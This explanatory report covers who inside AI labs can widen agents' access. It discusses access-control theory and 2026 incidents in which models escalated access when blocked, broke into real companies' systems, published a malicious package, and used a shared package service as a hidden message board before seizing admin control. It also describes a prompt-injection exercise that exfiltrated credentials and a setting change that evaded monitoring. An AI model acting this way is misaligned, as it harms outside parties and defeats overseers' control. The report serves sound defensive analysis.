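# Who inside an AI lab can expand a model's permissions and affordances

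## What a model can reach inside a lab, and who can change it

Companies that develop large AI models, usually called AI labs, also use those models in their own work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, models write code, run experiments, produce training data and check the work of other models. Agents do much of this work. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps instead of only answering a question. People at the lab decide what an agent can act on, such as a code repository, a database or a computing cluster. They can also expand its access later, sometimes without noticing.

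A lab's use of its own models is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research group Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Labs generally use a model internally before they release it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. The agents working inside a lab can therefore be more capable than anything a customer can use.

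The labs also run a great many agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The companies count differently, so their figures aren't comparable. People see very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50.

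### Fewer safeguards, more access

Developers train the models they offer the public to refuse harmful requests, and usually run classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Inside the lab, some of these safeguards may be missing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how labs often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. In 2025, Stix and colleagues offered the inference that internal safeguards would be weaker in general, partly because safeguards tend to reduce capability somewhat and partly because reputation and customers give a lab more reason to polish a public product than an in-house tool.

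The evidence since then is mixed. When Anthropic described incidents in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it said the models had run without the classifiers and monitoring it applies to public releases, though they had kept their safety training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to limit what an agent can touch. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that execute model-written code, and has reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic escapes its monitoring. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which those models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

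A model used inside a lab can have more access than one offered to the public. On the public claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container without access to the user's files. An internal agent may be able to read the lab's proprietary code, edit experimental code, connect to other internal AI systems and launch training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists all of these as access that labs never grant externally. Charnock and colleagues add model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the pipelines that test models for safety.

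*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. It adds, "Today that level of access is routine." The post splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as models gain capability and access. Agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so holding them back also means giving up more. Anthropic judges that deployment is worth the risk if engineers can cap the damage.

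That argument depends heavily on the cap. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assessed the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was then using widely for research, training and security, in some settings without frequent human interaction. It describes six ways a model might do serious harm from inside the company, including undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved, and that limits on its access could not by themselves rule out any of the six. It did report one firm limit: the model had no permission to manage access controls, so it was not authorized to grant access. Both documents describe a single company, and neither gives the number of its agents with the broadest access.

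### Permission, affordance, credential and effective access

Suppose a lab assigns an agent to repair failing tests in its codebase. A rule forbids the agent from using the internet, and a firewall blocks direct connections. But the agent can call an internal service that summarises documents, and that service can fetch pages from the public web.

A permission is a rule that allows a named person or agent to perform a named operation on a named resource. The agent here has permission to call the summarising service but not to open a web page. An affordance is something in the agent's surroundings that it can use to act, such as the service or the shell, the text window in which it types commands. A credential is a key, token or password that proves to a system who is asking, and the service probably requires one. Effective access is everything the agent can reach, directly or through other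 systems, whatever the rules say, and here it includes the public web.

An expansion is any change that adds to a model's effective access or removes a safeguard on it. Suppose an agent uses a service that handles only files stored at the lab, and the service's engineers add web fetching for another team. A reviewer comparing the agent's permissions before and after would find no change, but the agent can now reach the whole web instead of a few internal systems.

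Researchers define these terms differently. Charnock and colleagues use affordances for the tools and websites an agent can use and permissions for the actions it may take. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the technical literature, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define a principal's authority as all the resources it may access and effects it may produce, and a permission as one unit of policy within that authority. In their terms, a grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. They also stress that an agent isn't authorised to use a tool just because the tool is available, and that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent that may read a document may not be allowed to send it anywhere. The old security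 rule that a system should check every protected operation is harder to follow with agents, because one call can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services.

Instructions restrain a model even less reliably than permissions do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator, told only to find the cheapest option, made a purchase, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. In a second case, an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. The user's wishes were clear enough in both cases, but the system was able to buy or delete, and nothing outside the model prevented it.

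A flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, resembles the case of the summarising service. Cowork could connect only to approved network addresses, which included Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it. An outside party showed that this address would accept files for any Anthropic account, including a stranger's. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating such a list as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves every function behind it. The company has since restricted the connection to the session's own token.

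### Apollo's three kinds of permission

Stix and colleagues sort the permissions an internal system might hold into three groups. Access permission covers reading and obtaining affordances, which range from computing power and sensors to the lab's code and the workings of its oversight systems. Write permission covers creating new affordances and making them available, as when a system writes most of the code for training future models. Execute permission covers using affordances to produce an effect elsewhere, such as by pushing code into the lab's repository, changing a dataset, calling other agents, moving a robot or directing people to carry out tasks.

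The names loosely resemble the read, write and execute permissions that operating systems attach to files. The paper calls the division "conceptually imprecise" when introducing it, but doesn't say exactly where the trouble lies. One problem is that the scheme clusters affordances "and, by extension, permissions", which blurs the difference between what is available to an agent and what the rules allow. The groups also overlap. Computing power falls under access, though an agent that uses a cluster is surely executing something on it, and writing code is in one group while committing the same code is in another. The power to give others access has no clear place in the scheme.

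Apollo's categories still work as a rough checklist. An agent that can read the training code is a smaller worry than one that can merge changes into it. Apollo's most serious case is a system with all three kinds of permission over its own weights, training or oversight, or over those of its successor. Apollo thinks this is possible where a lab has set no limits beforehand. In 2025, it had no public evidence of what internal systems could reach. Anthropic's 2026 documents fill part of that gap, though they don't use Apollo's categories.

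### Five routes to a wider reach

Labs publish little about what each role has the power to do, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the work each role does. An evaluation owner is the person who designs and runs a test of a model.

| Route | What changes | Who can typically do it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal grant | A rule gives the agent a new permission | Infrastructure engineer, at a researcher's request; an executive for the largest decisions |
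| Configuration change | A setting in the agent's surroundings | Infrastructure engineer; evaluation owner; an agent that edits configuration files |
| An employee's own credentials | The agent acts with its user's access | Any researcher, engineer or executive who starts an agent |
| Safeguard removed for a test | A filter, a monitor or refusal training drops out | Evaluation owner or researcher, sometimes at an outside tester's request |
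| Shared service | A system the agent already uses gains new reach | Infrastructure engineers who run the service; an outside supplier; another agent |

Access policies are designed for formal grants, in which someone asks for access, someone with the power to give it agrees, and the rule changes. The most consequential decisions include deploying a new model internally and weakening the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues place these approvals with safety committees and senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for a lab's scaling policy. They expect labs to start delegating some of these approvals to agents soon, but their reading of the public record is that people still make the decisions.

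Configuration changes are more mundane and probably far more common. In March 2026, with Anthropic's consent, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring of internal agents. In Charnock and colleagues' retelling, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the traffic was much less likely to be monitored. Anyone able to edit that setting could have removed a safeguard without changing any permissions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of the company's recent internal tests found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Misconfigured test environments elsewhere at Anthropic and at Meta had worse results in 2026.

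Nobody has to expand an agent's permissions for it to act with an employee's own credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on its user's machine with access to that person's files, shell and network unless a sandbox narrows it, so a senior engineer's agent starts with roughly a senior engineer's access. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a harmful set of instructions, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent the cloud credentials on the machine to an outside address. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In Cowork, by contrast, the user's credentials stay outside the agent's environment, and the agent gets a narrower token for each session, which the company can revoke separately. Anthropic leaves open whether agents in general should have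 their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend.

Labs usually have a good reason to remove a safeguard for a test. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do first needs its refusals and filters removed, and labs have given outside testers such as METR and SecureBio variants of this kind. The tester can ask, but someone inside the lab has to switch the safeguard off and remember to restore it. Safety then depends heavily on what else surrounds the model. The Anthropic tests that ran without classifiers and monitoring used dedicated machines, separate from the company's sensitive internal systems. This separation protected Anthropic better than it protected the outside organisations that the models reached.

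Shared services are the hardest route to watch, because the person who makes a change may not know about the agent it affects. Anthropic warns that the supplier of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after a lab has approved it. Ordinary office software can create the same problem. After the February exercise, staff posted the working instructions in an internal Slack channel for discussion, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

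Agents can also expand one another's access. In some internal set-ups, one AI system decides which others to call, with little human oversight. An agent that starts a sub-agent gives it a task and some access, but safeguards may not cover the sub-agent. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls to sub-agents entirely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions", rules on which permissions an agent may hand to another, because an agent that is competent at its own task may be a poor judge of whether another agent deserves trust. Agents may also affect one another's access through the code they write. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging by November 2026, and some of that code presumably configures other agents.

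### Authorised, careless and malicious expansion

An expansion is authorised when someone with the power to make it does so on purpose and through the agreed process. It is careless when nobody intended the wider reach, or when someone intended part of it and did not check what else the change allowed. It is malicious when someone deliberately widens a model's reach for a purpose the lab would not approve. The same change to a setting can be any of the three. An engineer who opens a test environment to the internet may be carrying out an approved plan, copying the wrong template or preparing a theft.

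Access can be authorised and still be unwise. Claude's access to take down an internal service is authorised, but whether it is a good idea depends on Anthropic's estimate of how rarely things go wrong. People can also authorise actions without considering them carefully. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Such clicks are recorded as approvals, though they are often closer to carelessness.

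Careless expansions can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Careless expansions can also spread between users. Stix and colleagues mention organisations that apparently let staff make their own modified versions of a base model, which coworkers may then reuse without checking what has changed.

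The same paper illustrates malice with scenarios, such as a rogue employee who tampers with the training of the next model, or who rewrites an internal system's standing instructions so that it always serves that employee's interests. The public record of 2026 is mostly about the other two kinds. Charnock and colleagues trace that year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a software vulnerability and to misconfigured environments, and do not mention employees acting in bad faith. This is only weak evidence that such employees are rare, because someone who widens access for their own ends has good reason to make it look like a mistake.

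Sometimes a model's reach grows without any person acting at that moment. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model escalate its access within its own working environment when something blocked its task. The three labels fit the earlier decisions of the people who set up that environment and left the extra access available, but none of them fits the model's behaviour very well.

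## The right to grant permissions

A researcher who may read a dataset cannot necessarily let anyone else read it. The power to grant permissions largely determines how far a model's access can spread. An agent that can change who reads what can give itself and other agents access to everything those rules cover, rather than only the dataset it was permitted to read. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls therefore matters more than a similar statement about any single system. It matters less if the model can use the permissions of someone who does manage them.

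### The access matrix

Computer scientists record both powers in a table called the access matrix. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) gave it a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing that needs protecting. Each cell lists what that party may do to that thing. The matrix for a small part of an AI lab might look like the one below. The network policy is a file that lists who may connect to the internet from the lab's computing cluster.

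| | Training code | Network policy | Internet from the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | read | owner | connect |
| Researcher | read, write | edit | none |
| Agent | read, write | none | none |

The agent may be less well contained than it looks here, because anyone who edits the network policy changes the right-hand column. The researcher can't connect now, but such an edit could change that within a minute.

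Lampson's scheme marks such powers explicitly. A holder can pass on a right only if it carries a "copy flag", while the "owner" of an object can give anyone any right over it. Lampson included the flag because, without it, nobody could stop an undebugged subordinate program from "wantonly giving away access to objects". That reason applies fairly well to AI agents too.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), ask whether there is any way for a user named O'Hara to reach a file X. Answering this requires checking whether the file's access list includes O'Hara, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. Some systems arrange these powers as a tree, with a department's administrator above its users. Anyone who may modify access at one point in the tree can give themselves access to everything below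 it.

### Can a right ever reach a given party?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) turned this kind of question into a mathematical problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands that can change it. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it makes a fixed series of changes, such as adding or deleting a right or adding a row. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files and uses its ownership of them to let a process called Joe execute one and read the other.

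The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. In the lab above, this could mean checking whether "connect" could ever appear in the agent's row. Owners can always grant rights, so almost any useful system would fail this test. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted parties from the matrix and asking what the others could do. This method does not work for an agent that runs under a trusted researcher's credentials, because the agent has no row of its own and deleting the researcher deletes the agent too.

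Harrison and colleagues proved that no general procedure can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. In their proof, they use only access rights to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a party in the matrix, and each party owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A party's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes a few rights and enters others. When the machine runs past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new party. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state, so no procedure can answer every safety question.

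The theorem doesn't rule out checking one particular system, or a whole class of restricted ones. Real computers also have limited memory, and if a system can't create new parties or objects, the question has a computable answer, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that solving it probably takes exponential time. Harrison and colleagues also found a procedure for systems whose commands each make only a single change, but they called such systems "not terribly realistic". In their own examples, even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about how hard these single-change systems are to check, but the main result stands.

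### Take-grant, a scheme that is quick to check

A more useful restriction appeared the same year. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that protection rules which look simple can interact in extremely complex ways, so that informal arguments for a system's security often miss something. Their answer, the take-grant model, draws a system as a network of arrows between parties and objects, each arrow labelled with rights. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules:

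- Take: a party with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds.
- Grant: a party with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own.
- Create: a party can make a new party or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: a party can give up rights it holds.

To find out whether a right can reach an agent, a checker looks for a path of take and grant arrows between the agent and someone who holds the right. Where the path runs through passive objects such as files, the arrows' direction must meet some extra conditions. Parties can keep creating new parties without limit, but the answer depends only on the starting network, and the time needed to find it grows only in proportion to that network's size.

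If two agents cooperate, a take or grant right that either holds over the other lets rights pass in both directions. Suppose agent A may take rights from agent B, and B has no rights over A. B can create a shared object and keep both take and grant rights over it. A takes B's grant right over the object and uses it to give the object one of A's own rights, which B then takes. Similarly, if a lab lets a supervising agent draw on a helper's access, the helper can gain the supervisor's access when the two cooperate, even if the lab intended access to flow only upwards.

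Take-grant is easier to check because its rules are fixed, whereas designers using the general model can write any commands they like. Bishop also surveys models between the two. If a system never deletes anything, the safety question is still undecidable when each command may test two conditions, but decidable when each may test only one. In another model, the question is decidable if nothing a party creates can have more rights than its creator, and if chains of creation can't loop back to an earlier kind of party.

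A lab should keep its rules on granting permissions simple enough to check. Each exception in a long list may be defensible, yet the list as a whole can leave nobody able to say what an agent could eventually gain access to. The rules on who may change access need to be few and regular, even if the rules on using a dataset are as intricate as the work requires. Policy-checking software does not remove this need, because the same mathematical limits apply to it.

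A safe model can still have an unsafe implementation. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, and the policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would let the agent write to anyone even though it checks the credential properly.

### A chain of grants, step by step

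The lab in the access matrix above has this kind of fault. The agent has its own row in the table, but suppose the agent actually runs under the researcher's credentials, as Claude Code does by default.

1. The researcher asks the agent to repair some training code and starts it on the cluster.
2. The agent needs a software package from the public internet. The firewall blocks the download, because the network policy doesn't list the researcher's account.
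3. The agent edits the network policy to add that account. The policy service checks the credential, finds that its holder may edit the file, and accepts the change.
4. The firewall loads the new policy, and the agent downloads the package.

Each check worked as its designers intended. An obstacle and a way around it were enough for the agent to act, even without a hidden motive. The system's records would list the researcher as the person who changed the policy.

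In the take-grant model, an arrow runs from the agent to the researcher, because borrowed credentials let the agent use whatever the researcher holds. A second arrow runs from the researcher to the policy, which can confer a connection, and a third runs from the policy to the internet. The agent can follow the whole path alone. In Bishop's terms, the transfer is a theft regardless of the agent's intent, because nobody who already had internet access has to grant it.

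If the agent had its own identity, the policy service would check the agent's permissions, find no right to edit, and refuse the change. The agent could still draft the change and ask the researcher to submit it. If the researcher's credentials are in a file on the same machine, the agent may also be able to use them to submit the change itself. Separate identities are also awkward to build. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the usual identity systems assume predictable software and a single party behind each request. An agent working for a researcher is less predictable, and both the agent and the researcher are behind its requests.

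The lab could instead take away the researcher's right to edit the policy. The agent would still run as the researcher, but its edit would fail because the researcher couldn't make it either. This also guards against the researcher's own mistakes. However, someone who needs a new connection would have to ask an engineer and wait. Engineers would keep the right, so an agent that an engineer starts under their own credentials could still edit the policy. The measure would reduce the number of people whose agents can do this, perhaps from hundreds to a handful.

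With outside review, the agent can submit the change, but the firewall doesn't load it until someone outside the session has approved it. This fails if the agent can supply the approval with the same borrowed credentials, or if another tool can write directly to the policy file. Approval by a second person has other weaknesses, but here it would at least show the new connection to someone who hadn't asked for it.

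Of these measures, giving the agent a separate identity would probably do the most good. The other two protect the network policy, while a separate identity cuts the agent off from every right in the researcher's row, including rights nobody has thought to worry about.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The case for giving an agent a separate identity rests on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have misused the privilege in question. Labs cut their employees' standing access for the same reasons. An agent using a researcher's credentials violates the principle from the start, because the lab set those permissions for everything the researcher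 does and the agent has only one task.

The smallest set of permissions also depends on how the agent does the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other pulls a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission the agent requests for it, even though the task can be done without the extra ones. A reviewer who sees only that plan could wrongly conclude that the agent is asking for the minimum. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent first look for an adequate plan within the access it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

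Least privilege is harder to apply to a program that works for several parties. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave the compiler a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

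The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to carry out the user's request. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two parties and no way to state whose it was using for which file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. To foresee this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, Tymshare's rules for opening files had grown to need fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either made a secure program insecure or broke a legitimate one.

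Many internal services at an AI lab are deputies in this sense, including the document summariser that fetches web pages for any agent that calls it. Agents are deputies too, and are unusually easy to confuse because they take instructions in ordinary language from whatever they read. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents that lists privilege escalation as a risk (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

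Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both names an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no token for it to give. Hardy was a senior architect at a company that built such a system, so he was not neutral. Saltzer and Schroeder had already pointed out that, in the simplest version, a holder can copy a token and pass it on without the owner's knowledge, and the owner cannot cancel the copies or easily list who has them. Capabilities make it clearer whose authority a program is using, but unless the designer adds restrictions, they also let almost anyone with access grant it to others.

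### Expiring grants and limits on passing access on

A lab can reduce the harm from a bad grant by giving it an end date. A Frontier Model Forum brief describes "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent receives a permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. The brief lists this as an open research question and notes that it makes agents less convenient, since much of their appeal is that they can do recurring jobs.

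Letting a permission expire doesn't undo what an agent did with it. In Harrison and colleagues' definition, a right leaks even if the same command deletes it a moment later, because a program could have copied the data in between. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that revocation can block future reads but can't recall information that has reached someone else, and that cancelling a credential doesn't cancel a request that another service is already carrying out.

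A time limit on a permission is weakest when the permission includes the right to grant further permissions. Suppose the researcher lets the agent edit the network policy for one hour. Any account the agent adds in that hour stays on the list after the permission expires, and any credential it issues still works. The time limit does little unless everything granted under the permission expires with it.

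Designers of early shared computers could limit how far access passed from user to user. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a bit that forbids copying a capability, and a counter that goes up each time someone passes the capability on and blocks transfers beyond a set depth. CTSS, an early time-sharing system at MIT, used a depth limit of two. Such a limit slows the spread of access, and an auditor has to trace each chain back only a fixed number of steps. The designs that Zhou and Zhang survey include credentials that each holder can narrow but that cryptography prevents anyone from widening. An agent could then give a sub-agent part of its own access, but never more access than it has itself.

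Even if no agent can pass on more authority than it has, the total can grow when it delegates to several others. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two others and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A lab would have the same problem with computing power if an agent with a budget of 100 processor-hours started five sub-agents and gave each of them the full 100. The remedy is a single shared budget from which each sub-agent must reserve hours before using them. The system must check what is left and reserve the hours in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents could claim the same hours.

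*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a problem that no token can solve. People who accept an authority tend to follow a certain range of its instructions without thinking, and current models comply with nearly anything that doesn't trip a safety filter. When A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the chain because no agent questions it. The paper proposes that agents recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person. That would help, but it relies on the model's judgement, which the other limits are meant to back up.

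### Open-ended research

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, but in research often no one does. An agent investigating why a training run failed may need logs from a system nobody had connected with the problem, so the person who starts the agent can't list that system in advance. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, poses as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that open-ended research is hard to verify afterwards, so whoever delegates it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. The obvious shortcut for a lab in a hurry is to grant every permission the agent might conceivably need.

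The usual reply is that the agent can request permissions as it works, so nobody has to list them in advance. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorisation. The lab permits limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan within its current access, and it sends a person a separate request for anything beyond that. To limit the number of requests, they would let one approval cover later steps that fall within the same decision.

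How well staged access works depends on how carefully people review the requests. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission request, and a lab running many agents could produce far more requests than anyone can read. If approvers grant every request, staged access only delays broad access. It works better when requests are rare and each includes a description of what the new access would allow.

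The objection that an agent's needs are hard to predict is strongest for resources such as logs, datasets and computing time, and much weaker for the right to grant permissions. An agent investigating a failed training run may need almost any of the lab's logs, but it seldom needs to decide who else can read them. A lab can therefore give agents fairly broad access to resources while withholding the right to grant permissions from nearly all of them by default. The exception is an agent that maintains the access system itself. Its job is to change the rules, so the lab can't simply remove its right to do so, and moving the work to a separate identity wouldn't help because that identity would need the same right. The main protection left is outside review of each change.

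## Misconfigured environments that gave models unintended access

Reviewers can only check changes that somebody submits. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, models reached the public internet though nobody had requested or approved that access. These incidents don't fit neatly with the idea that every expansion of access is a change, because an engineer can build a test environment with an open internet connection from the start, and no setting changes if nobody modifies it afterward.

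A model gains unintended access when someone starts it in a misconfigured environment. It can then reach whatever the environment can reach, including things the environment's builders had forgotten or never knew about. Someone expands the model's access while deciding something else, such as whether to run a test or share a credential. An investigator therefore has to compare the access people intended with the access the model had, and ask who could have noticed the difference.

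### Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular is a company that tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models for several labs. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic intended its models to take these tests without internet access and told Claude in the prompt that it had none, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

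The post describes three incidents over six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database of production data. Anthropic later assessed that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

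In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search of old transcripts had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, after it could not abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. The January run is the earliest known use of an open connection in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, so the fault probably lasted about six months or more. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. It identified the first three incidents by July 24 and told Irregular on July 27. Any tests Irregular was running for other labs during those three days may have had the same fault.

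Irregular's engineers could have found the problem earlier by testing the connection before each evaluation. Anthropic had the transcripts, and a careful reader of any of the four from Opus 4.7 might have found it too, because in each one the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

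Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, explains why the runs were hard to spot. These runs made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and the trouble usually started hundreds of turns into a run. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag much of what a model is supposed to do. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. These reasons explain why reading the logs is difficult, but not why nobody checked whether the machines were online.

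Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Open internet connections in several scenarios suggest a shared template or a standing practice rather than a one-off mistake. Irregular also says that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, so an engineer there might have regarded an open connection as normal while Anthropic assumed there was none. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but the first lesson it lists is to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer.

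The test's fictional company name matched a real company's, which made things worse. Irregular says it normally checks its fictional names against real companies, but missed this match through human oversight because the domain was not widely known. It also warns that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are three different explanations, and that Irregular doesn't say which one applies. Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking names would directly address only the problem of new domains.

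An engineer at Irregular could therefore change what Claude could reach without having any permissions in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic later concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since April, it had been hardening its own infrastructure through a company-wide effort that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

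The prompt added little additional protection. "You have no internet access" describes an environment but doesn't forbid anything. The description was also false, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions.

### OpenAI's shared package service

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search took place on OpenAI's own systems. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two cases. For example, Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* wrongly places the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, among Irregular's tests.

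OpenAI's technical report, released in late August, describes a research environment in which each run got its own isolated container. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access or tools, while others could do limited browsing or install software. Agents installed software through Artifactory, an internally hosted service that fetched packages from the public internet. Many workloads shared the same Artifactory credential by design.

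OpenAI intended Artifactory to supply software to the agents, but the shared credential also let agents write files there that other agents could read. On May 12, an agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. They didn't need to exploit any vulnerability to do this, because OpenAI had given them broader permission than its intended purpose required.

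Artifactory was also a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it had internet access that the agents' containers lacked. From May 26, agents exploited flaws in the service to get online, and a month later they gained administrator control of it. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board and the internet in June |
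| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research environment, which responders traced to a hacking test using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise | Staff revoked credentials, rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
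| July 7 | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual identity-related activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

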